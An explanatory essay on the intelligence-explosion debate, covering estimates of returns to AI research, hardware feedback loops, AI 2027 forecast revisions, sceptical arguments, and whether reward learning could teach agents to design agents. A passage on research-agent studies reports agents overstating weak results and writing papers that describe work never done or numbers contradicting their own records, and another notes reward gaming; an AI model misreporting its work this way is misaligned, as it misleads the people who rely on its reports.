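A later estimate is less favourable. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares efficiency gains with the growth of inputs at AI labs, rather than with the number of researchers in a whole field. If about two-thirds of research output depends on computing power, the effective returns to labour fall about threefold, to below 1.

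There are also fewer independent estimates than papers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, simulates the process in more detail, adding the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. But both this paper and Eth and Davidson's rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so if both find an explosion plausible, those findings are not independent evidence.

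Progress could still be fast by ordinary standards if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software first doubles in one month and λ is 1. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software becomes about 30 times as productive in under a year. They compare this very roughly to the present yearly gain from better software, better chips and more spending combined. With r at 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the curve reaches infinity in less than three months. Both cases assume that the first doubling takes a month. They put the current doubling time at about six months, and their ballpark guess is that full automation would cut it to a month or two.

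### More labour or smarter minds

In this equation, a stock of chips can run a growing number of AI workers, but the workers need not become any smarter. Ord therefore also calls the efficiency explosion a labour explosion.

Eth and Davidson account for smarter systems by counting a new capability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This works when a better researcher does the job of two worse ones, but less well when the better researcher has an idea that no number of worse ones would have had, because the improvement then can't be expressed as a number of extra researchers.

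*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes all models that measure research in a single unit of efficiency. It uses a model in which AI automates one task after another, and gaining the ability to do a new task is different from doing an old one more cheaply. It also cites a 2026 model by Cunningham and Shetty that compares AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach only to a certain height. More AI pickers would clear the lower branches sooner but still couldn't reach the apples at the top.

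The difference matters because much of the progress in AI has come from new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think these have contributed more than efficiency has. They point out that GPT-4, which was more capable than GPT-3.5, excited developers much more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was faster and cheaper. Efficiency can also lead to greater capability, since a company that learns to train models at half the cost can train a larger one for the same money. A labour explosion would therefore probably produce smarter systems as well. How much smarter they would be is a separate empirical question and can't be inferred from r.

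The labour model replaces Chalmers's proportionality thesis with the premise that r is above 1. People can at least try to measure r, whereas there is no agreed scale for testing the proportionality thesis. The model's conclusion is weaker than Chalmers's, because a much larger workforce is not yet a superintelligence.

### Explosions through chips and factories

The argument so far assumes a constant amount of computing power. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers two further feedback loops, which run through hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips, which run more AI systems. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots make more chips, which also run more AI systems. Forethought puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and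 80% for chip production. These figures are judgments, which the piece supports only with qualitative explanations.

Historical data partly support the higher figure for chip technology. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier report in which Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be too high. These estimates imply that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing power five to seven times.

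In the simplest model, the values of r for software and hardware add. If doubling cumulative research doubles software efficiency 0.5 times and the computing power a company can buy 5 times, it doubles the AI workforce 5.5 times. Growth accelerates if the sum is above 1, so improvements in chips could sustain the acceleration even if software improvements alone could not. But a better chip design adds no AI workers until a factory has made the chips, so this loop is slower than one that only changes code.

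More computing power helps software progress even if AI plays no part in supplying it. In the first row of the table, r is 0.86 and software progress slows. If computing power doubles every year, progress instead speeds up from one doubling a year towards a limit of six, and it is most of the way there after ten years. The "fizzle" verdict therefore applies only if the stock of chips has stopped growing.

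*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics to the whole economy. In its model, progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output funds more research. Growth is explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes the model reach infinity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, which is a strong condition.

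These routes weaken the claim that an intelligence explosion requires agents that design better agents. AI systems design chips in the chip-technology loop, but they may design nothing new in the chip-production loop, since unchanged AI systems could build more copies of existing factories. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the economic growth rate, whereas automating research alone might not.

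Copying alone produces only exponential growth, because twice as many machines build twice as many machines. For the percentage growth rate to keep rising, something else has to improve, such as the cost of a factory. Copying an AI system also doesn't make it more intelligent. But extra chips can produce more intelligent systems with very little new design. As Eth and Davidson note, GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and it could write working computer code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Somebody has to train the larger model, but they can use an existing recipe.

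### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* puts dates on this view. The scenario, published on 3 April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from AI systems that automate coding to superintelligence, with the final stages taking place during 2027. That year was not a confident prediction. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for human-level general AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

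In the first check on the scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, meanwhile brought its forecasts forward. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

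In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. A starting uplift of 1.2 would instead give spring 2029, and one of 4 would give autumn 2027.

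Two other methods, one using the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and the other using company revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a modest reason, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the underlying model leaves out AI's contribution to hardware research.

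The latest forecast, from 10 November 2026, is considerably more aggressive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. They changed their minds because of an estimate by the AI evaluator METR of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. By their calculation, the estimate puts actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

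They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. A more basic weakness is that one estimate for one company moved the forecast by more than a year. Reaching the milestone also wouldn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that, according to the post's subtitle, "will happen in 2027 after all". A company could fully automate its research and still have an r below 1, in which case each doubling would take longer than the last on fixed hardware.

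## The case that self-improvement will stay slow or stall

Some sceptics about an intelligence explosion deny that there is a self-improvement loop, because they think AI systems cannot do the parts of AI research that matter. Others accept the loop but expect its gains to fade. A third group expects AI to keep improving quickly while society takes a long time to absorb it.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the opposing view along similar lines into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. A shortage of good ideas would be evidence mainly against the second prediction, and slow courts and hospitals would be evidence only against the third.

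The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the gains from self-improvement will fade. This is a more serious objection than denying that a self-improvement loop exists, which has become hard to do because AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. Anyone who still denies it has to mean a fully autonomous loop.

### Good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad concedes more than many critics do, accepting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he rejects the assumption that rapid growth would last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion.

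Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. His example closest to AI is computer chips, where the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling chip capacity every two years only by spending far more on research. Thorstad grants that AI researchers might handle a large stock of knowledge better than people do, but he argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

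He is right about that, but the chip figures fit an explosion better than he suggests. Chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do chip research, progress would have accelerated even as ideas got harder to find. Thorstad replies that even a mild decline in productivity becomes large over many cycles, but the decline stops an explosion only if productivity falls faster than the workforce grows.

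For AI itself, some recent estimates are less favourable to an explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress is getting faster but each unit of it is getting more expensive. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. At the low end of Eth and Davidson's range, an r of 0.5, its strength would only have to double.

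Naam also saw no sign in September 2026 that AI progress was accelerating. That claim is now out of date, because in November METR estimated a speed-up at Anthropic and attributed it mostly to AI. His doubt about the strength of the self-improvement loop is still reasonable, because AI could make research faster once without each later round making it faster again.

### What more computing power has bought

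Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

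A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy considers what would happen if machine design had returns like those in chess, with a machine's rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine that rose from a million to a trillion on some scale of intelligence would then improve only twice as fast, and its growth would be barely faster than linear. The author finds such returns very plausible for machine design but says nobody can know.

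This evidence depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about ten each time.

Thorstad challenged defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and said nobody had done so. METR has since provided one: the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This meets his challenge but does not prove him wrong about intelligence, because a system that can do a two-day task is not obviously twice as intelligent as one that can do a one-day task. To assess the feedback loop, it would be more useful to know how much design work each system can do.

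### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single observation from early in computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that returns hold up over many generations. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Restating the proportionality thesis in terms of design ability does not fix the example, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

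These objections defeat the example but do not show that the thesis is false. AI progress has also made the last objection less important, because researchers can now, instead of arguing from Turing, test how well AI systems design other systems.

Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance either too modest or too speculative. He doubts that a system would leap ahead rapidly by reading the Library of Congress, because humanity already has that library and it has "only taken us so far". Language models have since gained a great deal from human text without suddenly becoming superintelligent, which supports his doubt. He also says Bostrom gives no evidence that a single software insight could produce superintelligence, and this is still a fair criticism.

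Thorstad also disputes the historical assumption behind Bostrom's steepest curve, which is that constant outside effort produces steady doublings at a rate roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of chip capacity) and better software. He points out that chip research grew eighteenfold, so the effort was not constant. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising and that Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth.

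Thorstad's conclusion goes too far, because Bostrom's formula measures absolute gains and each doubling of chip capacity adds more capacity than the one before. Over 21 doublings, the yearly gain grew about two-millionfold while research effort grew eighteenfold, so recalcitrance fell more than 100,000-fold. If the chips had supplied their own research effort in proportion to their capacity, growth would have followed roughly dI/dt = I^1.8, which still reaches infinity in finite time. Thorstad's conclusion holds only if intelligence rises much more slowly than chip capacity, for example as its logarithm, so his objection to Bostrom depends on his argument about computing power and intelligence.

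### Slow steps and physical limits

One slow step can hold up a whole process, a point Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become instantaneous and the rest do not change, the process becomes ten times faster and cannot speed up further unless the remaining steps do.

OpenAI's own figures show that automation can be uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). If a team did only the research tasks and agents instantly completed 46% of the work, the team would still be less than twice as fast.

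By the same arithmetic, a long delay could end abruptly. The maximum speed-up is tenfold when 90% of the work is automated and a hundredfold when 99% is. Slow progress during partial automation is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after full automation. There could still be a bottleneck if experiments need scarce computing power, since more AI researchers would not immediately produce more chips.

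Physical limits are a different kind of obstacle because automation cannot remove them. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These constraints make it harder to improve individual chips, but a company can still buy more chips or write software that uses them better. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that thinking machines could be much more efficient than those built so far. Thorstad's examples do not show that growth will stop soon after machines reach human ability.

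### Intelligence outside the individual mind

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, raised a more basic objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, whose main points Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, because a brain works as one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. In his view, most human intelligence is stored in civilization, and people's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their brains do. Improving one mind would therefore do little unless everything around it improved too.

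Chollet argued that people with extraordinary intelligence do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary results, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cited von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Chollet also relied on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no method beats brute-force search on random problems. Aaronson thought the theorem could not support useful claims about the limits of AI. Designing a better learning algorithm is not a random problem, since methods that work on one task often work on others.

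Chollet's point about culture has held up better than his denial of general intelligence. Language models became capable by learning from civilization's written record, as his account suggests. But that also makes the record less of an obstacle, since every copy of a model starts with much of it. An AI doing research inside a company also has code, chips and colleagues. AI's abilities are still uneven. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve famous open mathematical problems but cannot do his video editor's job. But he considers it better than GPT-3 at basically everything, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system can only be good at particular things.

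Chollet argued from history that science had absorbed exponentially more effort while progressing roughly linearly. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected human intelligence to keep rising at the same linear pace. This argument's strength depends on what "linear" means. If it means a steady number of doublings per decade, chips fit, and they would have improved explosively if they had done their own research. If it means a steady absolute gain, returns are far worse and a loop would probably fade. Yudkowsky's warning about extrapolating from the work of unchanging human brains also applies.

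In his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that progress comes from the wider economy rather than the individual mind, because most innovation consists of small improvements that many people make, trade and copy. He argued that an AI would need a vast stock of particular knowledge and skills, which no single architecture could replace. He therefore thought it unlikely that one project would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. Many of Engelbart's ideas succeeded, but the whole industry adopted and extended them, and his own group never pulled ahead.

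Recent AI development supports part of Hanson's view, his emphasis on accumulated content. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared the training data and architectures that researchers used from 2019 to 2026. They found that in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. But Patel argues that the data improved mainly through better ways to filter it and to produce synthetic data, which is ordinary machine learning work that AI systems might take over. A single design can also matter a great deal. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation but proved useful for generating text and images too.

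Hanson's argument also does not rule out the workforce loop that Eth and Davidson describe, since one company running enough AI researchers could make the many small improvements itself. His argument is strongest against the idea that one program will suddenly leave everyone else behind.

### Research without an answer key

The more recent sceptics doubt that skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended research. A computer can easily verify that a program runs faster, but not that a research question was worth asking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They do not rule out the self-improvement loop, since they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously.

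Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6.

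Poor judgment did more damage than a lack of technical skill. The agents tested sensible ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Within ten hours, they dropped their most ambitious aims. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also left more than half of the credit unspent.

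Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. A second run on one question, with a different model and scaffold, produced nearly all the same failures, which makes a simple fault in the first set-up less likely. But the agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and companies have since released stronger models. The experiment also cannot show that the gap is growing, because that would take repeated measurements of open-ended work, which Kapoor and his co-authors plan to make.

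Two October 2026 studies also support this view. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 research directions from scientists at US national laboratories, mostly outside AI. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

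Patel replies that AI research has many verifiable measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen (which pre-training also tries to improve), how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He thinks AI could become very good at the narrow job of improving such scores, and that the results would carry over to other abilities, as they did with the transformer. One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work is finding a measure that captures the real goal and that a system cannot game.

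Both could be right about different parts of research. An AI that is excellent at improving a given score could speed up progress a great deal while people choose the scores. The loop would then be limited by how fast people chose new ones, though this might not slow it much if one good score gave the AI months of work. Full automation would require AI to choose the scores too, and in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues the agents were poor at comparable judgments.

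Salvaggio, who questions the "self" in self-improvement, argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics owe much to training that rewards a model when a program can confirm its answer. In each improvement loop, an automatic signal of this kind replaces human judgment, so the loop can be no better than the signal. Copies of one model also share their training and tend to converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to microphone feedback.

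The comparison fits a model that learns only from its own writing, but it fits less well when agents run experiments, because the results contain information that no copy of the model had before. But new information helps only if the agents act on it, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment mostly kept going after reviewers told them what was wrong.

### A fast loop with slow effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being like a separate species. The newer essay by all three uses medicine as an example. AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years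 because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat that delay as fixed and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster.

Slow institutions might not slow the feedback loop itself. An AI company can test a new training method on its own chips without waiting for a drug regulator or persuading a hospital to change its routines. It relies more on outsiders to build data centres and power supplies, so institutions could slow an explosion that depends on new hardware more than one that runs through software alone. AI could therefore improve explosively inside a few companies while most workplaces changed gradually.

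AI could have large effects even if self-improvement fades. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Noah Smith wrote that he was agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not one occurred.

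## Can agents trained by reward learn to design agents?

Reinforcement learning has improved AI's coding and mathematics. If it could also teach a system to design other agents, it would provide a training method for Good's loop. Alexander asked in 2021 whether it could, replying to four RL researchers who had made a much broader claim.

### The hypothesis that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its related abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", as the lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022) quote them. An agent that has to keep earning reward in a complicated world will do better if it can see, remember and communicate, so on this view it will learn to do those things. Silver and his co-authors made this argument for knowledge and learning, perception, social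 intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. They were encouraged by successes such as AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning system that mastered Go.

They then conjectured that intelligence could emerge in practice from sufficiently powerful RL agents. That would make RL a direct path to general AI, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The conjecture is bolder than the hypothesis because someone can understand what intelligence is for without knowing how to build it, just as they can understand that eyes serve survival without knowing how to build an eye.

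The paper has also met objections that do not concern agent design. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that a single number is an adequate reward, whereas Silver and his co-authors held that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals. The blog post *Reward Is Not Enough* calls the hypothesis ambiguous. It is trivially true if the learner is evolution, which did produce intelligent animals, but doubtful if the learner is an individual brain. A young songbird, for example, should find it rewarding to sing well, but should also find practice more rewarding the worse it sings. One reward signal cannot serve both purposes, and birds have separate signals in separate parts of the brain. Brains also learn a great deal by prediction, without reward, and the post suggests that a general AI would need components that do the same.

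### The skill that builds the learners

Alexander picked an ability missing from the list, the ability to design RL agents. This is intellectual work, and well-known learning algorithms such as DQN and PPO took a lot of ingenuity. He calls the part of intelligence that researchers use for this work RL-solving intelligence. A general AI should be able to do whatever humans can do, so it should have RL-solving intelligence. If reward is enough to produce a general AI, it must also be enough to teach an agent to design RL agents.

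Alexander is asking for evidence more than refuting the claim. He reads Silver and his co-authors as generalising from six abilities to all abilities, and he wants somebody to show that RL also leads to the ability to design agents before drawing that conclusion. An earlier version of the paper included a second thesis, that it is "not trivial" that RL leads to this ability.

Whether humans can design good enough RL agents in the first place is a separate question. Alexander combines the possible answers as follows.

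| | Humans can design good enough RL agents | Humans cannot |
|---|---|---|
| RL can teach agent design | Strong evidence for the conjecture | Even if RL could lead to general AI, it is not a practical path for humans |
| RL cannot teach agent design | RL does not lead to general AI, because it misses a human ability | Again, not a practical path for humans |

In the bottom left cell, "good enough" has to mean good by some standard other than being able to become a general AI, because an agent that could become one would by definition learn to design agents. Alexander therefore has to look for an independent standard.

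He also describes a regress. Suppose researchers show that an RL agent can learn chess. A general AI should be able to do what they did, so they must next show that RL can teach an agent to design a chess-learning agent. If they succeed, they must then show that RL can teach an agent to build that kind of designer, and so on, with each success adding another ability to demonstrate. Alexander concludes that nobody can prove the conjecture by demonstrating abilities one at a time, and that a proof would need some way to avoid this step-by-step process. The regress is less of an obstacle to building such a system than to proving that it will work. One general skill at writing learning programs might cover every level, much as a child who understands multiplication doesn't have to learn each product separately.

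Alexander also argues, less convincingly, that an environment would have to reward agent design directly. If it rewarded something else that seems to require agent design, a clever agent might find a way to earn the reward without designing agents. Image classifiers, for instance, have learned to associate malignant tumours with the rulers that appear in the photographs. This is a good reason not to be confident in advance that indirect reward would work, but it is no reason to expect it to fail. Silver and his co-authors claim that reward can produce the ability to generalise. An agent trained on many programming and mathematics problems might be able to write a learning algorithm without ever having been rewarded for writing one.

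A defender of the conjecture could also argue that humans are RL agents and some humans design RL agents, so RL agents can design RL agents. Alexander accepts that humans are RL agents in the limited sense that a person could sit at a screen and compete in a tournament of RL environments, as people compete at chess. But this shows only that a general AI should be able to enter the tournament too.

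In a stronger sense, the environment would be reality and the rewards would be pleasure and pain. The conjecture would then be trivially true, but Alexander doubts that anyone can make this sense precise. Silver and his co-authors count an agent's body as part of its environment, and the brain is part of the body, so it is unclear what is left to be the agent. It is also unclear whether the punishment for touching a hot stove comes at contact or only when the signal reaches the brain. Alexander compares the idea to Newtonian physics, an excellent approximation that passed many tests but later failed others that nobody had thought of at first.

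### An environment that pays for good children

To escape the regress, Alexander proposes an environment that pays a parent agent according to how good its child agents are. His formal definitions determine what counts as a child. Observations and actions come from fixed finite sets. The agent function π must return an action for every finite history that ends in an observation and a reward, and the environment function μ must respond to every finite history that ends in an action, as well as to the empty history ⟨⟩ at the start. If p stands for an observation and its reward together, the two functions produce an infinite sequence:

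p₀ = μ(⟨⟩), a₀ = π(p₀), p₁ = μ(p₀, a₀), a₁ = π(p₀, a₀, p₁), …

By this definition, a program that freezes on even one possible history is not an agent. The definition does not require learning, so a program that always answers 0 qualifies.

An agent measure f is a function that takes an agent's code and returns a number. For any such f, the environment M_f works like this:

1. Generate a pseudo-random number k.
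2. Ask the parent to spend k actions (keystrokes, in effect) writing the code of a child and a mathematical proof that the child is an agent.
3. Apply f to the child. If the parent did not supply both a child and a valid proof, the score is −1.
4. Give the parent this score as its reward.
5. Go back to step 1.

In Alexander's illustration, the parent starts with no knowledge. Asked for k = 17 keystrokes, it types gibberish and gets −1, and the same happens at k = 33 and k = 29. Many turns later, at k = 107, it types a valid answer by luck. The answer describes a child that always takes action 0 and proves that the child never gets stuck in an infinite loop, because it is a constant function. The child is nearly worthless, but its score under f is 0.000000000013, which is still better than −1, so the parent has something to learn from.

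Fixing the number of keystrokes, k, for each child keeps the parent from maximizing its reward by writing many trivial children quickly. Suppose the parent can write a child worth 1 in ten keystrokes, any better child takes at least a hundred, and no child is worth more than 2. If the parent could choose the length, then in a hundred keystrokes it would get 10 from ten trivial children but at most 2 from one better child. When M_f fixes the length, writing a shorter child doesn't bring the next reward sooner, so the parent does best by writing the best child that fits. The range of k therefore limits what the parent can write, so a learning algorithm that takes 5,000 keystrokes to write and prove will never appear if k stays below 5,000.

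The proof keeps M_f from freezing. To score a child, f might run it on a set of tests, and if the child loops forever on one of them, f never returns a number and the parent never gets another reward. M_f cannot check for such children first, because by Rice's theorem no procedure can correctly decide for all source code whether it is the code of an agent. A written proof is easier to check, since a program can test each step against fixed rules.

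The drawbacks are that the parent has to learn formal mathematics as well as programming, and that M_f rejects any genuine agent that the parent cannot prove is an agent. An engineer would probably replace the proof with a time limit, giving −1 to any child that takes too long to answer. This would reject some slow but genuine agents, but it would let the parent concentrate on design.

### Measuring how good an agent is

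What we learn from M_f depends entirely on f. Silver and his co-authors did not propose such a measure, and Alexander complains that this makes it hard to know what they mean by a "sufficiently powerful" agent.

The best-known candidate comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π:

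Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits gets about a millionth.

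The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complex polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simpler explanation.

On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than the chess computer Deep Blue, because it gets some reward in very many environments, while Deep Blue gets a great deal in one complicated environment and almost none elsewhere. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank, and thought that some learning algorithms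 might not be far behind them.

No algorithm can compute Υ exactly, because none can compute K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general method can determine which will eventually stop. If M_f used Υ as its f, it would therefore never finish step 3.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a version that can be run. Their test generates random programs in a tiny programming language, treats each one as an environment, and averages the rewards that the agent earns. It generates short programs more often than long ones, which replaces the weights in the formula. The test discards any environment that needs more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, and about 90% of programs stay within this limit. In episodes of 100,000 turns, the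 agents ranked as expected, from random behaviour at the bottom through several simple learners to MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, at the top. However, MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its top rank in shorter episodes. A parent rewarded for its children's scores on a short test would therefore learn to design quick learners, even if slower ones eventually did better.

Usable measures exist, but they take a lot of computation. Legg and Veness ran most of their agents through 10,000 sampled environments. At 100,000 turns per environment, scoring one child takes a billion turns. A parent that needed to learn from a million valid children would use a million billion turns.

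The choice of programming language also affects the scores. Legg and Veness point out that if the test used a list-based language like Lisp, environments that are easy to describe with lists would count for more, and an engineer would raise an agent's score fastest by improving its performance in them. A parent in M_f would have the same incentive. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. If that criticism is right, Υ would lead the parent to design children suited to simple worlds, and those children might not cope with the real one.

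The more serious problem for an intelligence explosion is that Υ barely depends on whether an agent can design agents. If f is Υ itself, M_f is not computable, so it is not among the environments in the sum. If f is a computable approximation, M_f can be in the sum once someone scales its rewards to fit under the cap, but its program has to contain a proof checker and the whole of f. Even if that program fitted into 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, its weight would be 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). A child that was a brilliant designer would therefore add almost nothing to its score by designing well. It could get a high score only if the general learning ability that makes an agent good in simple environments also happened to make it good at design.

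### Objections and replies

Alexander expects some readers to object that designing agents is too big a job to count. Silver and his co-authors consider only agents with bounded memory that have to act in real time. For example, an agent that takes too long to decide whether to run from a lion will be attacked. Alexander answers that a general AI should be able to do what humans can do on a sabbatical or in a large, well-funded team with supercomputers, not only what they can do under immediate threat, though it may need the same resources and as many collaborators. He is right about what "general" requires, but at a billion turns per child, running M_f for long enough may be unaffordable.

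A defender might instead argue that evolution is a case of RL and has already produced people who design RL agents. Alexander replies that evolution does not give out rewards. Mutations spread or die out, and this is hard to turn into a reward signal. Suppose an organism got +1 for every child. A mutation that increased both fertility and sensitivity to heat would earn high rewards for generations, until a heat wave killed every descendant. An organism's fitness depends on the fitness of its descendants, and he sees no canonical way to reduce that to one number that would settle, for example, whether twenty weak children are better than three strong ones.

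This reply means that evolution does not count as evidence for the power of reward, but it does not affect Chalmers's argument from evolution's lack of foresight. That argument matters more for an intelligence explosion because it does not depend on RL.

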